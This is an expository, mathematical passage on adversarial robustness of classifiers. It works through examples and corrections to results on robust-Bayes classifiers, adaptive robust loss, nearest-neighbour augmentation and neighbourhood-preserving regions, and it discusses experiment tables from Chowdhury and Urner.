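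The bound is conservative. At radius 0.1 in the touching-classes example, it allows the robust optimum a 0/1 loss of 0.2, but the actual loss is 0.08. Keeping the guaranteed loss below 0.01 requires a radius of at most 0.005, at which the robust optimum errs on only 0.4% of examples. Choosing the radius by this rule also requires knowing the Bayes classifier, which is what the learner is trying to find. For the three clusters, any tolerance below 0.6 limits the radius to 0.5 everywhere, even at C.

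### How much too large is too large?

Chowdhury and Urner (2021) use Observation 3 to argue that even a radius slightly too large can be disastrous. They claim that, for any tolerance $\epsilon$, there is a strongly separable distribution on a line for which the Bayes and robust-Bayes classifiers disagree on half of the data at every radius above the largest safe one. They give no separate proof and say only that it would be similar to the proof for two points.

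If the distribution consists of two points, the largest safe radius is $d/2$ for any tolerance below 1, but the claim holds for every robust-Bayes classifier only when $r$ exceeds $d$. When $r$ is between $d/2$ and $d$, some robust-Bayes classifiers, such as the constant ones, mislabel half of the data, while others mislabel nothing.

Adding more points does not remove the problem. For any finite set of points with deterministic labels and any tolerance $\epsilon$ below 1/2, let $r^{*}$ be the largest safe radius. We can modify a robust-Bayes classifier at a radius just above $r^{*}$ by keeping its labels on the balls around the points where it is robust and correcting the label of every data point outside those balls. This cannot raise the robust loss, so the modified classifier is still robust-Bayes. Any point that is still mislabelled lies inside the ball of a point with the other label,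 and if the radius is close enough to $r^{*}$, the two points are at most $r^{*}$ apart. The mislabelled point was therefore already in the margin area at radius $r^{*}$, and all such points together have probability at most $\epsilon$. So just above the safe radius, some robust-Bayes classifier is always nearly accurate.

The practical lesson is only slightly weaker than the observation suggests. When several classifiers tie on the robust loss, a learner that minimizes this loss won't necessarily choose the accurate one, and once the radius has doubled, there may be no accurate classifier among them.

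### Close losses, different classifiers

The last part of Theorem 1, which says that the classifiers themselves are similar, applies only to deterministic labels. Chowdhury and Urner show in Observation 2 that it can fail when labels are noisy. Their inputs are uniformly distributed over the two rectangles $[-2,-1]\times[-1,1]$ and $[1,2]\times[-1,1]$. The probability of label 1 is $1/2+e/2$ in the upper half of each rectangle and $1/2-e/2$ in the lower half, where $e$ is the label bias. When $e$ is small, the labels are close to coin tosses.

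The Bayes classifier predicts 1 in the upper halves and 0 in the lower halves, with a 0/1 loss of $(1-e)/2$. Its margin area is a strip reaching $r$ above and below the horizontal axis. The strip covers $4r$ of a total area of 4, so the margin rate is $r$ (the paper gives it as $0.5r$). Since the robust loss is 1 in the strip and equals the 0/1 loss elsewhere,

$$\mathcal{L}^{r}(h^{*})=(1-r)\,\frac{1-e}{2}+r=\frac{1-e}{2}+\frac{r(1+e)}{2}.$$

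A rival classifier gives label 0 to the whole left rectangle and label 1 to the whole right one. It is right half of the time. The rectangles are 2 apart, so for radii up to 1 its boundary can stay clear of every ball, and its robust loss is also 1/2. The rival has the lower robust loss when

$$\frac{1-e}{2}+\frac{r(1+e)}{2}>\frac12,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad r>\frac{e}{1+e}.$$

No third classifier does better than both. We can show this by cutting the rectangles into vertical lines. If the label changes far enough from both ends of a line, the robust loss is 1 on a stretch of length $2r$ and at least $(1-e)/2$ elsewhere on the line. If the label doesn't change, or changes only near an end, the average loss on the line is at least 1/2.

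This threshold differs from the paper's. The paper states Observation 2 for every radius with margin rate at most $\epsilon$, including radii arbitrarily close to zero, and claims in the proof that the result holds for $r\ge e/2$. With a label bias of 0.1, the correct threshold is about 0.091. At a radius of 0.05, the Bayes classifier has a robust loss of 0.4775 and beats the rival. At 0.1, its robust loss is 0.505, and every robust-Bayes classifier is constant on each rectangle.

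The main point of the observation still holds after the correction. At a radius of 0.1, the margin rate is 0.1. The two classifiers have 0/1 losses of 0.45 and 0.5 and robust losses of 0.505 and 0.5, which are as close as Theorem 1 guarantees, but they disagree on half of the data. Making $e$ smaller extends this behavior to smaller radii, though for any given distribution the behavior stops at some positive radius.

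Label noise has this effect because disagreeing with the Bayes classifier at an input $x$ adds only $|2\mu(x)-1|$ to the expected 0/1 loss there. This amount is $e$ in the rectangles, so reversing half of the labels adds $e/2$ to the loss. The same calculation gives a milder version of the theorem's last part. If $|2\mu(x)-1|$ is at least some constant $c$ for all inputs, the classifiers disagree on at most $\Phi_P(r)/c$ of the data, with $c=1$ for deterministic labels. A little label noise weakens the guarantee only slightly, and the classifiers can disagree widely only where labels are nearly random.

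### Ties and surrogate losses

Several of these examples have more than one robust-Bayes classifier, and the tied classifiers can differ in accuracy. In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) calls two robust-Bayes classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if every relabeling of the points where they disagree gives another robust-Bayes classifier. The robust-Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all robust-Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

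In one of Frank's examples, a tenth of the inputs have label 0 and lie between −1/4 and 1/4 on a line. The rest have label 1 and lie on both sides, out to −1 and 1. At a radius of 1/8, it is optimal to give every point label 1, for a robust loss of 0.1. The classifier that labels every input correctly has a robust loss of 0.2, because it exposes more label 1 inputs near the borders to attack than it protects label 0 inputs in the middle. But any set of points between −1/8 and 1/8 can be given label 0 without changing the optimal robust loss. Such a set is too far from the label 1 inputs to expose them, and too small to protect more than a single point in the middle. Giving the whole interval label 0 halves the error rate from 0.10 to 0.05. Frank suggests that choosing carefully among robust-Bayes classifiers could reduce the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

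When both labels are equally likely, the touching classes have the other kind of tie, so the optimum is not unique even up to degeneracy. At a radius of 0.1, every vertical boundary from 0.4 to 0.6 has a robust loss of 0.2, though the error rate is zero for the boundary at 0.5 and 0.1 for the boundaries at 0.4 and 0.6. Labels still cannot vary freely between 0.4 and 0.6, because fine stripes of alternating labels there would raise the robust loss to 0.4.

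When 60% of examples have label 1, the robust-Bayes classifier is unique. Label 1 inputs then outnumber the label 0 inputs matched with them throughout the strip, so every robust-Bayes classifier must be robust on practically all label 1 inputs. All robust-Bayes classifiers therefore have the same robust loss on label 1, which meets one of Frank's criteria for uniqueness when the distribution has a density.

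In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) proves a theorem about the second meaning of consistency. Under reasonable assumptions on the distribution, a convex surrogate loss is consistent for the robust loss if and only if the robust-Bayes classifier is unique in this sense. Cross-entropy is a convex surrogate loss, so it is consistent for the touching classes at 60% and inconsistent at 50%, although the geometry is the same.

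The two points show how a surrogate can fail, although they have no density and so fall outside the theorem. Suppose a network gives each input a score, with positive scores meaning label 1, and the radius is more than $d/2$, so that some point $z$ lies in both balls. Under attack, cross-entropy is at least the average of $\log(1+e^{-s})$ and $\log(1+e^{s})$, where $s$ is the score at $z$. This average is smallest at $s=0$, where it equals $\log 2\approx0.693$. If the network gives a score of 0.01 to points nearer to $x_1$ and −0.01 to all others, its cross-entropy under attack is 0.698, and this approaches the minimum as the scores shrink toward zero. But the robust loss stays at 1, compared with a minimum of 1/2, because it depends only on the signs of the scores.

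A consistent surrogate does not ensure accuracy, though. For the touching classes at 60%, minimizing cross-entropy under attack brings the robust loss to its minimum of 0.16, but the resulting classifier mislabels 8% of examples.

All of this assumes that the learner can choose any classifier. Awasthi and colleagues argue that learners in practice need consistency within the family of classifiers being trained, such as networks of one architecture, and that neither kind of consistency implies the other. They report that the known positive results for the robust loss assume its lowest possible value is zero. This requires deterministic labels and a distance of at least $2r$ between inputs with different labels, so these guarantees apply only when the radius is not too large.

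### What happens as the radius shrinks

For distributions with a density, one can see the robust loss as the 0/1 loss plus a charge for the length of the decision boundary. The probability of the margin area is roughly $2r$ times that length, with more weight where the data are dense. Morris and Murray write the expected robust loss as

$$\mathcal{L}^{r}(h)=\mathcal{L}^{0/1}(h)+r\,\mathrm{Per}_r(h),$$

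where $\mathrm{Per}_r(h)$ approaches a weighted boundary length as $r$ goes to zero. In the rectangles example the Bayes boundary crosses both rectangles and gains little accuracy, because the labels are nearly random. Above a radius of $e/(1+e)$ it is no longer worth its length, and the robust optimum drops it altogether.

As the radius approaches zero, the penalty disappears, so the robust optimum should approach the Bayes classifier. Earlier results showed that the volume on which the two disagree shrinks to zero, which still allows small regions of wrong labels far from the true boundary. Morris and Murray rule these out by proving convergence in the Hausdorff distance, which is small only if every point in each classifier's label 1 region is close to the other's label 1 region. For inputs on a line with deterministic labels, Frank proves a related result that each boundary of a suitably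 chosen robust-Bayes classifier lies within $r$ of a boundary of the Bayes classifier. This limits how far a boundary can move, but boundaries can still vanish, as all of them do in her example.

The first known rate of convergence was of little use for high-dimensional inputs. It bounded the Hausdorff distance by a constant times $r^{1/(k+2)}$, where $k$ is the input dimension. For a 784-pixel MNIST image and a radius of 0.01, that factor is 0.994. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, replace this bound with one whose rate does not depend on the dimension. In any bounded region, the distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt r$ if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and a constant times $r$ if it is smooth. Their examples indicate that neither rate can be improved. The constants do depend on the dimension,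 typically polynomially.

Under these assumptions the loss of accuracy is even smaller. The two class densities are equal at the Bayes boundary and diverge gradually on either side, so labels near the boundary are almost random and predicting the other class there adds little 0/1 loss. If a smooth boundary moves by a distance of order $r$, the added 0/1 loss is of order $r^2$.

The theorem's assumptions exclude most of the troublesome cases above. The densities must be continuous, there must be data everywhere, and the difference between the classes must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Two isolated points violate all three conditions. The touching classes also violate the assumptions because their densities jump at the border, and in that case the added 0/1 loss is of order $r$ rather than $r^2$. The constants also depend on the unknown densities, so the theorem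 cannot be used to tell whether a given radius, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10, is small enough.

Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Tsipras and by Nakkiran, who built problems on which no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust. They conclude that a sufficiently flexible family of classifiers can avoid this conflict. However, such flexibility can require a lot of data. Their finite-sample theorem assumes that both labels occur everywhere in the region, so labels must be noisy throughout, and it requires a sample of order $r^{-Ck}$, with $C$ between 3/2 and 3. That is between a thousand and a million examples for two-dimensional inputs and a radius of 0.1, but more than $10^{600}$ for MNIST images at the usual radius of 0.3.

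## How does the adaptive robust loss size its balls?

Chowdhury and Urner use a separate radius for each input, based on the distribution, with the margin-canonical Bayes classifier $h^{*}$ as the standard.

### The definition and its minimum

Let $B^{h}(x)$ be the largest ball around $x$ on which a classifier $h$ keeps a single label. If $h$ changes its label arbitrarily close to $x$, this ball is just the point $x$. Chowdhury and Urner define the adaptive robust loss as

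$$\ell^{ar}(h,x,y)=\mathbb{1}\big[h(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ B^{h^{*}}(x)\not\subseteq B^{h}(x)\big].$$

A classifier incurs a loss of 1 if it mislabels the input or its ball is smaller than that of $h^{*}$, but making its ball larger than that of $h^{*}$ does not reduce the loss.

For $h^{*}$, the second condition compares a ball with itself, so it never holds. The adaptive robust loss of $h^{*}$ therefore equals its 0/1 loss on every example, and its expected adaptive robust loss is $\mathcal{L}^{B}$, the lowest possible error rate. No classifier has a lower expected adaptive robust loss, because this loss is never below the 0/1 loss. So the two losses have the same minimum expected value for every distribution, and every classifier that attains the adaptive minimum is a Bayes classifier. With a fixed radius, the minima are equal only if some Bayes classifier has a margin area of probability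 zero.

The loss still distinguishes between equally accurate classifiers. In the three-cluster example, the balls of $h^{*}$ have radius 0.5 at A and B and 4 at C. A classifier that places its second switch at 8.5 makes no errors, but the switch lies inside C's ball, so its adaptive robust loss is 0.4. Any second switch between 1.5 and 5 gives a loss of zero, since B's ball ends at 1.5 and C's begins at 5. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's regions, which need not be balls, would allow only a second switch at 5.

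### An exact standard is hard to meet

The definition has a defect that Chowdhury and Urner do not discuss. In the earlier example, label 0 inputs lie between 0 and 1 on a line and label 1 inputs between 3 and 4. The classifier $h^{*}$ switches at 2, so the ball around every label 1 input extends exactly to 2. A classifier that switches at 2.01 gives the wrong label to the part of each of these balls between 2 and 2.01. Its adaptive robust loss is therefore 0.5, although it labels every input correctly and every input is at least 0.99 from its boundary. The loss is still 0.5 if the classifier switches at 2.0001.

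A learner cannot determine exactly where the classes end from a finite sample, so it will almost never place its switch at exactly 2. Its 0/1 loss can reach zero while its adaptive robust loss stays at 0.5, no matter how many examples it has. A learner therefore cannot be consistent for the adaptive robust loss on distributions like this one.

Slightly smaller balls solve the problem. If a classifier has to keep its label only within 90% of each radius, the balls around label 1 inputs reach no lower than 2.1, so a classifier that switches labels at 2.01 passes. Where the classes touch, a small shift of the boundary then causes failures only among inputs close to it, and the share of inputs that fail shrinks to zero as the shift does.

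### Distances between examples

Nobody can compute the adaptive robust loss from a sample, because it depends on $h^{*}$ and so on the whole distribution. The empirical version replaces the unknown boundary of $h^{*}$ with distances that anyone can measure. For an example $(x,y)$ and a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled examples, let

$$\rho_S(x,y)=\min\{\|x_i-x\| : (x_i,y_i)\in S,\ y_i\neq y\}$$

be the distance from $x$ to the nearest sample point with a different label. If the sample contains only one label, Chowdhury and Urner set this distance to infinity or to the diameter of the space. Each example gets a ball of radius $c\,\rho_S$, where $c$ is a constant that the user chooses. The empirical adaptive robust loss is the share of examples whose ball the classifier does not label entirely with the example's own label:

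$$\mathcal{L}^{c\text{-}ar}_S(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[h(z)\neq y_i \text{ for some } z \text{ within } c\,\rho_S(x_i,y_i)\text{ of }x_i\big].$$

If $c\le 1/2$, balls with different labels never overlap. Suppose that a point $z$ lay in the balls of two examples $x_i$ and $x_j$ with different labels. Neither $\rho_S(x_i,y_i)$ nor $\rho_S(x_j,y_j)$ can exceed $\|x_i-x_j\|$, because each example is a candidate for the other's nearest opposite neighbour. By the triangle inequality,

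$$\|x_i-x_j\|\le\|x_i-z\|+\|z-x_j\|<c\,\rho_S(x_i,y_i)+c\,\rho_S(x_j,y_j)\le 2c\,\|x_i-x_j\|\le\|x_i-x_j\|,$$

which is impossible.

With full balls in the input space, any $c>1/2$ causes a conflict in every sample with two labels, unless the same input occurs with both labels. Chowdhury and Urner's remark that some geometries allow a larger $c$ without conflict is therefore wrong for such balls. The two differently labelled examples that are closest together are each other's nearest oppositely labelled neighbours, so their radii add up to $2c$ times the distance between them and their balls overlap. No classifier can then give each ball its own example's label throughout, although the overlap may contain no real data, in which case accuracy does not suffer.

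How close do these balls come to those of $h^{*}$? Let $\rho(x)$ be the distance from an input in the support to the region of the other class, which $\rho_S$ approaches as the sample grows. The radius $R^{*}(x)$ of the ball of $h^{*}$ satisfies

$$\tfrac12\rho(x)\le R^{*}(x)\le\rho(x).$$

Any point less than $\rho(x)/2$ away from $x$ is closer to $x$ than to the other class, which gives the lower bound. A ball with a radius above $\rho(x)$ contains part of the other class, which gives the upper bound. Cluster C attains the lower bound, with the other class 8 away and a radius of 4. Inputs from touching classes attain the upper bound, because their distance to the other class is also their distance to the boundary. No single $c$ matches the radius in both cases, but given enough data, $c=1/2$ never requires a larger radius than $h^{*}$ achieves.

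The empirical loss is also much less strict than the exact loss. For the classifier that switches at 2.01, the empirical loss with $c=1/2$ approaches 0.01 as the sample grows, while the exact loss is 0.5. A label 1 input at $3+t$ has a ball that ends at $2+t/2$, so the classifier fails only on inputs with $t$ below 0.02. The empirical loss is therefore more usable than the exact loss, but it is not an estimate of the exact loss.

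### The four points, worked through

Chowdhury and Urner illustrate the effect of local radii with four points in the plane. With $c=1/2$, the points on the left get a radius of 0.1 and those on the right get 0.55. A flat boundary runs at height 1 throughout, while a raised one is at height 1 on the left and 1.45 on the right.

| Point | Label | Distance to nearest opposite point | Radius | Flat boundary | Raised boundary |
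|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | passes | passes |
| (−1, 1.1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | passes | passes |
| (1, 0.9) | 0 | 1.1 | 0.55 | fails | passes |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.55 | passes | passes |

The ball around $(1,0.9)$ reaches up to 1.45, so the flat boundary cuts through it and has an empirical loss of 1/4. The raised boundary has an empirical loss of zero. With a fixed radius of 0.1, the two boundaries had the same loss.

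The result depends on $c$. When $c$ is 1/11 or less, the radii on the right are at most 0.1, and the flat boundary passes at all four points. When $c$ is 2/3, the balls in each pair overlap, so every classifier fails on at least two of the four points. The flat boundary fails on three and the raised boundary on all four, while a classifier that gives every point the same label fails on only two. When $c$ is too large, the loss is again lowest for an inaccurate classifier, as happens with a fixed radius that exceeds the distance between the classes.

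### Filling the balls with new examples

The idea of training on these balls came from an observation about ordinary networks. Chowdhury (2021), in *Novel Examination of Interpretable Surrogates and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, trained small networks on data that lay along curves in the plane and colored the rest of the plane by each network's predicted label. The networks were accurate on the curves, but their decision boundaries often ran very close to the curves because nothing in the training data pushed the boundaries away.

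Adaptive data augmentation provides such a reason. For each training example $(x_i,y_i)$, the procedure finds the nearest example with a different label, draws $m$ points uniformly at random from the ball of radius $c\,\rho_S(x_i,y_i)$ around $x_i$, and labels them $y_i$. A learner then trains on the augmented data as it would on any other data set. In the four-point example, the new points on the left stay within 0.1 of the originals, while those on the right spread up to 0.55 and push the boundary toward the middle of the gap.

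Checking whether a network gives one label to an entire ball is computationally hard, so Chowdhury and Urner also propose estimating the empirical loss by checking $m$ random points in the ball. These can miss the points an attacker would look for. If a flat decision boundary passes at half the radius from the centre, it cuts off about 20% of a disc, and at least one of ten random points will fall beyond it 89% of the time. In thirty dimensions, the same boundary cuts off only about 0.15% of the ball, and ten points will detect it about 1.5% of the time.

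### Does augmentation preserve accuracy?

Chowdhury and Urner prove that augmentation with $c=1/2$ does no lasting harm to 1-nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. They assume deterministic labels and inputs in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$. Let $r$ be the largest radius whose margin rate is at most $\epsilon$. Their theorem states that the classifier has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the sample size satisfies

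$$n\ \ge\ \frac{3^{d}\,d^{d/2}}{e\,\epsilon\,\delta\,r^{d}},$$

where $e\approx2.718$. The proof divides the cube into small cells and shows that errors occur only in cells without examples or close to the boundary of $h^{*}$.

Each cell is a cube of diameter $r/3$, so there are about $t=(3\sqrt d/r)^{d}$ of them. A cell of probability mass $p$ contains none of the $n$ examples with probability $(1-p)^n\le e^{-np}$. It therefore contributes at most $p\,e^{-np}\le 1/(en)$ to the expected total mass of the empty cells, and all cells together contribute at most $t/(en)$. By Markov's inequality, the total mass of the empty cells exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability at most $t/(en\epsilon)$. The sample size in the theorem makes this at most $\delta$.

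Now suppose that an input $x$ falls in a cell that does contain an example. If the cell contains one with the opposite label, $x$ is within $r/3$ of it and so lies in the margin area of $h^{*}$. Otherwise the cell contains an example $x_i$ with the same label as $x$, and the classifier errs only if $x$ is closer to the ball of some opposite example $x_j$ than to the ball of $x_i$. Let $z$ be the point of $x_j$'s ball that is closest to $x$, and let $s=\rho_S(x_j,y_j)/2$ be that ball's radius. Three steps then limit the distance from $x$ to $x_j$:

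- Since $x$ is within $r/3$ of $x_i$, it is also within $r/3$ of $z$, and so $z$ is within $2r/3$ of $x_i$.
- The radius $s$ is at most half the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$, so $2s\le\|x_i-x_j\|\le\|x_i-z\|+\|z-x_j\|\le 2r/3+s$, which gives $s\le 2r/3$.
- The distance from $x$ to $x_j$ is therefore at most $r/3+2r/3=r$.

So $x$ again lies in the margin area of $h^{*}$ at radius $r$, which has probability at most $\epsilon$. The factor of 1/2 matters in the second step because it keeps a distant example's ball from reaching deep into the other class.

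### What the proof leaves open

The proof in the 2021 version bounds the probability that an input falls in an empty cell by $\epsilon$ and the probability that it falls in the margin area by another $\epsilon$, so it shows an error rate of at most $2\epsilon$, not $\epsilon$. Using $\epsilon/2$ throughout repairs this but requires a larger sample. For touching classes, whose margin rate is proportional to the radius, halving $\epsilon$ also halves $r$, so the sample has to be 8 times as large in two dimensions and 2,048 times as large in ten. Consistency is unaffected because the error rate still goes to zero as the sample grows.

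The second gap is that the argument above is about whole balls, while the classifier uses only points drawn from them. Chowdhury and Urner say that the argument holds equally for any number of drawn points, but their formal definition of the augmented data leaves out the original examples. Suppose an example at 0.3 has label 0, an example at 0.84 has label 1, and a test input at 0.34 has true label 0. The two examples are 0.54 apart, so each has a ball of radius 0.27. If the new points land at 0.05 and 0.6, the test input is closer to 0.6 and gets the wrong label, even though it shares a cell of width 0.05 with an example of its own label and can be well outside the margin area.

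Keeping the original examples closes this gap, since every input in an occupied cell is then within $r/3$ of an original example. Chowdhury's algorithm keeps them, because it appends the new points to the existing data. Without the originals, the classifier is still consistent if the boundary of $h^{*}$ has probability zero. An error away from the boundary can occur only if a new point lands in an outer shell of its ball, and this shell thins to zero as examples get closer to the test input. But this argument does not give the sample size in the theorem.

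That sample size is also very large. With $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and $r$ all equal to 0.05, the formula requires about 1.06 million examples in two dimensions and about $9\times10^{24}$ in ten. Data confined to a thin part of the cube need far fewer, because only cells with positive probability matter. For data along a curve, the number of these cells grows like $1/r$ rather than $1/r^{d}$. The theorem is best read as a statement about the large-sample limit.

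It also concerns 1-nearest-neighbour, which has little use for augmentation. Without any new points, this classifier already has an empirical adaptive robust loss of zero on its own training set for every $c\le1/2$. Any point less than $\rho_S(x_i,y_i)/2$ from $x_i$ is closer to $x_i$ than to every example with a different label, so its nearest neighbour must have the label $y_i$. Neural networks do need augmentation, but for them Chowdhury and Urner only conjecture that any learner consistent for the 0/1 loss remains so after augmentation with $c\le1/2$.

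Taken literally, the conjecture is false. A counterexample is a learner that reads its training list two examples at a time. If both labels occur in the list but the two examples in every pair share a label, it returns a constant classifier. Otherwise it behaves like some consistent learner. With independent examples this pattern becomes vanishingly rare, so the learner is consistent. With augmentation at $m=2$, the list consists entirely of such pairs, so the learner always returns a constant. This learner is artificial, but it shows that a proof for neural networks must use some property of the networks beyond consistency. In 2022, Chowdhury and Urner nevertheless presented the nearest-neighbour result as an argument that robustness should not be at odds with accuracy.

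### Mislabelled neighbours and sparse samples

The theorem's assumption of deterministic labels is essential. With label noise, 1-nearest-neighbour is not consistent even without augmentation, because it copies the label of the closest example. If noise flips 10% of labels, a Bayes classifier errs 10% of the time. With plenty of data, 1-nearest-neighbour errs when exactly one of the two labels, the neighbour's or the test input's, has flipped, which happens 18% of the time. *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor* (2016) lists studies of nearest-neighbour consistency going back to Fix and Hodges in 1951.

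Noise shrinks the radii more directly, because a single mislabelled example becomes the nearest opposite neighbour of every example around it. If the four-point data included a fifth example at $(1.02,0.9)$ mislabelled as 1, the radius at $(1,0.9)$ would fall from 0.55 to 0.01.

Wrong labels shrink the radii more as the sample grows. On the line with a gap between 1 and 3, the input 0.5 has a radius of about 1.25 at $c=1/2$ if all labels are correct. Suppose instead that 1% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 examples are wrong. About five of the 500 examples between 0 and 1 then have label 1. The nearest of them is on average about 0.08 from the input, so the radius falls to about 0.04. With 100,000 examples, it falls to about 0.0005. The ball of $h^{*}$ at this input still has radius 1.5, because the noise doesn't change which label is more likely at each point. At any constant noise rate,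 the estimated radii in regions full of data shrink toward zero, and augmentation does little more than copy the original examples.

Sparse samples cause the opposite error, a ball that is too large, because the nearest opposite example in a sample can be much farther away than the other class itself. If touching classes fill a unit cube, the correct radius for an input right at the border is zero. With a sample of 1,000 examples in two dimensions, the median distance from such an input to the nearest opposite example is about 0.02, so $c=1/2$ gives a radius of about 0.01. In ten dimensions the median distance is at least 0.47 and the radius at least 0.23. Balls with different labels do not overlap in either case, but about half of each ball around a border input lies in the territory of the other class. The condition $c\le 1/2$ prevents contradictions within the sample but does not guarantee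 that the new points are labeled correctly.

### Experiments on small data sets

Chowdhury and Urner tested the augmentation on five synthetic data sets, each with two classes arranged along curves in the plane, and on six small data sets from the public UCI repository. They used networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. For the synthetic shapes, they drew 1,000 training examples and added four random points around each. They also trained networks on points drawn at a fixed radius, between 0.1 and 16, or on the original examples alone. For the UCI data, they first rescaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1.

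The experiments differ from the theory in two ways. The training balls had $c=2/3$, which is outside the range the theorem covers and guarantees some overlap. For the closest pair of oppositely labelled examples in the plane, about 14% of each ball lies inside the other, and about 7% of the new points land nearer to the example with the wrong label. To estimate the adaptive robust loss, the experiments used smaller balls with $c=1/2$ and counted a failure if the network mislabelled the test point or gave a different label to any of ten random points in its ball.

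For each loss, the table below gives the best result among all fixed radii, with that radius in brackets where only one attained it.

| Data set | 0/1 loss, no augmentation | 0/1 loss, best fixed radius | 0/1 loss, adaptive | Adaptive robust loss, no augmentation | Adaptive robust loss, best fixed radius | Adaptive robust loss, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sines | 0.104 | 0.071 (0.1) | 0.038 | 0.288 | 0.169 (0.1) | 0.140 |
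| S-figure | 0.044 | 0.016 (0.1) | 0.017 | 0.352 | 0.043 (0.5) | 0.039 |
| NNN | 0.212 | 0.095 (1) | 0.040 | 0.384 | 0.197 (1) | 0.090 |
| Circles | 0.013 | 0 (0.5) | 0 | 0.448 | 0.178 (2) | 0.254 |
| Boxes | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.343 | 0.223 (1) | 0.208 |
| Iris | 0.043 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.078 (0.1) | 0.087 |
| Breast cancer | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.135 | 0.069 (2) | 0.072 |
| Bank notes | 0 | 0 (0.1) | 0 | 0.080 | 0.048 (0.1) | 0.017 |
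| Heart disease | 0.163 | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.347 | 0.379 (0.1) | 0.360 |
| Immunotherapy | 0.185 | 0.111 (0.1) | 0.074 | 0.263 | 0.233 (1) | 0.174 |
| Parkinson's | 0.068 | 0.068 (0.5) | 0.051 | 0.142 | 0.154 (0.5) | 0.163 |

Adaptive augmentation had the lowest 0/1 loss, or tied for it, on ten of the eleven data sets. On the S-figure, a fixed radius of 0.1 did slightly better, although Chowdhury and Urner write that adaptive augmentation always ranked first on the synthetic shapes. Adaptive augmentation also had the lowest adaptive robust loss on six data sets. On circles, its adaptive robust loss was 0.254, compared with 0.178 for a fixed radius of 2, though that radius raised the error rate from zero to 2.4%. On the heart disease and Parkinson's data, networks without augmentation had the lowest adaptive robust loss.

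The strongest evidence for local radii is that the best fixed radius for the adaptive robust loss ranged from 0.1 to 2 across tasks, and a poor choice could greatly increase the error. A radius of 2 was the best fixed choice for circles but led to an error rate of 37% on NNN, compared with 4% for adaptive augmentation. Chowdhury and Urner suggest that adaptive augmentation can remove the need to search for a good radius on each new task. This seems to me the most useful result of the experiments, and it doesn't require adaptive augmentation to have the lowest error in every comparison.

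Several of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The error rates for the heart disease, immunotherapy and Parkinson's data are multiples of 1/43, 1/27 and 1/59, which suggests test sets of about those sizes. If so, adaptive augmentation beat the next-best network by a single test example on each. The tables give one figure per network and no error bars. On the breast cancer data, the lowest adaptive robust loss came from a fixed radius of 2, twice the full range of every feature, which is hard to explain as sensible robustness. The augmented training sets were also five times as large as the originals, so part of the gain over plain training could come from more updates to the network. The networks with fixed radii were trained on equally many points, so this does not affect the comparison with them.

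The adaptive robust loss also evaluates networks at the same distances that adaptive augmentation uses for training, so Chowdhury measured losses at a series of fixed radii as well. For each radius, she moved a point up and down by that distance along each feature in turn, and counted a failure if the network's label changed at that radius or any smaller one. She reports that adaptive augmentation combined low error with good robustness over a range of radii, while fixed augmentation typically led to a higher error rate.

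None of these tests included a search for the worst point in a ball, and the experiments did not include adversarial training. A few random points cover a ball reasonably well in two dimensions, but not in the many dimensions of an image. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model for telling 3s from 7s, shifting each of the 784 pixels in a random direction typically changes the model's weighted sum about 28 times less than shifting each in the most harmful direction, if the weights are of similar size. A network could therefore pass a random test at its local radius and still fail under an attack at a small fraction of that radius.

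## Which classical learners become as robust as the data allow?

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri ask which existing methods approach the margin-canonical Bayes classifier as the sample grows, without changing the training examples as adaptive data augmentation does. They study non-parametric methods, which label a point by a vote among training examples instead of fitting a fixed set of parameters. Nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers can do so under conditions somewhat stricter than those needed for accuracy. Histogram classifiers can fail to, even though they also become accurate in the limit.

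### Regions instead of balls

Suppose that each input $x$ has a region $U_x$ in which a classifier must keep its label. The astuteness of $h$ over these regions is

$$A_{\mathcal{U}}(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[h(z)=y\ \text{ for all } z\in U_x\big].$$

The regions can have any shape. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call the ones they used for the three clusters neighbourhood preserving regions. If label 1 is more likely at $x$, let $O(x)$ be the part of the support where label 0 is at least as likely as label 1. If label 0 is more likely at $x$, swap the two labels. The region of $x$ is then

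$$V_x=\{z : \|z-x\|<\mathrm{dist}(z,O(x))\}.$$

If the two labels are equally likely at $x$, the region is $x$ alone.

Such a region need not be a ball. If label 0 fills everything below a horizontal line and an input $x$ with label 1 lies at height 2 above the line, the points closer to $x$ than to the line form the inside of a parabola that opens upward. Its lowest point is at height 1, and it is 4 wide at the height of $x$ and 8 wide at height 5. The largest disc around $x$ that fits inside has radius 1, which is half the distance from $x$ to label 0. In general, the largest ball around $x$ that fits inside the region has a radius of half the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of the other class, because no point outside the region is closer to $x$ than the midpoint between those two points.

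If label 1 fills the whole area above the line, the margin-canonical Bayes classifier assigns label 1 throughout the disc of radius 2 around $x$, and Chowdhury and Urner's adaptive loss requires a classifier to do the same. The bottom of that disc lies outside $V_x$, in the regions of other inputs closer to the line.

### How much robustness costs no accuracy?

By Theorem 4 of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, the margin-canonical Bayes classifier $h^*$ loses no accuracy when it must also be robust on these regions. The proof is that every point in $V_x$ is closer to the class of $x$ than to the other class, so $h^*$ gives it the same label as $x$.

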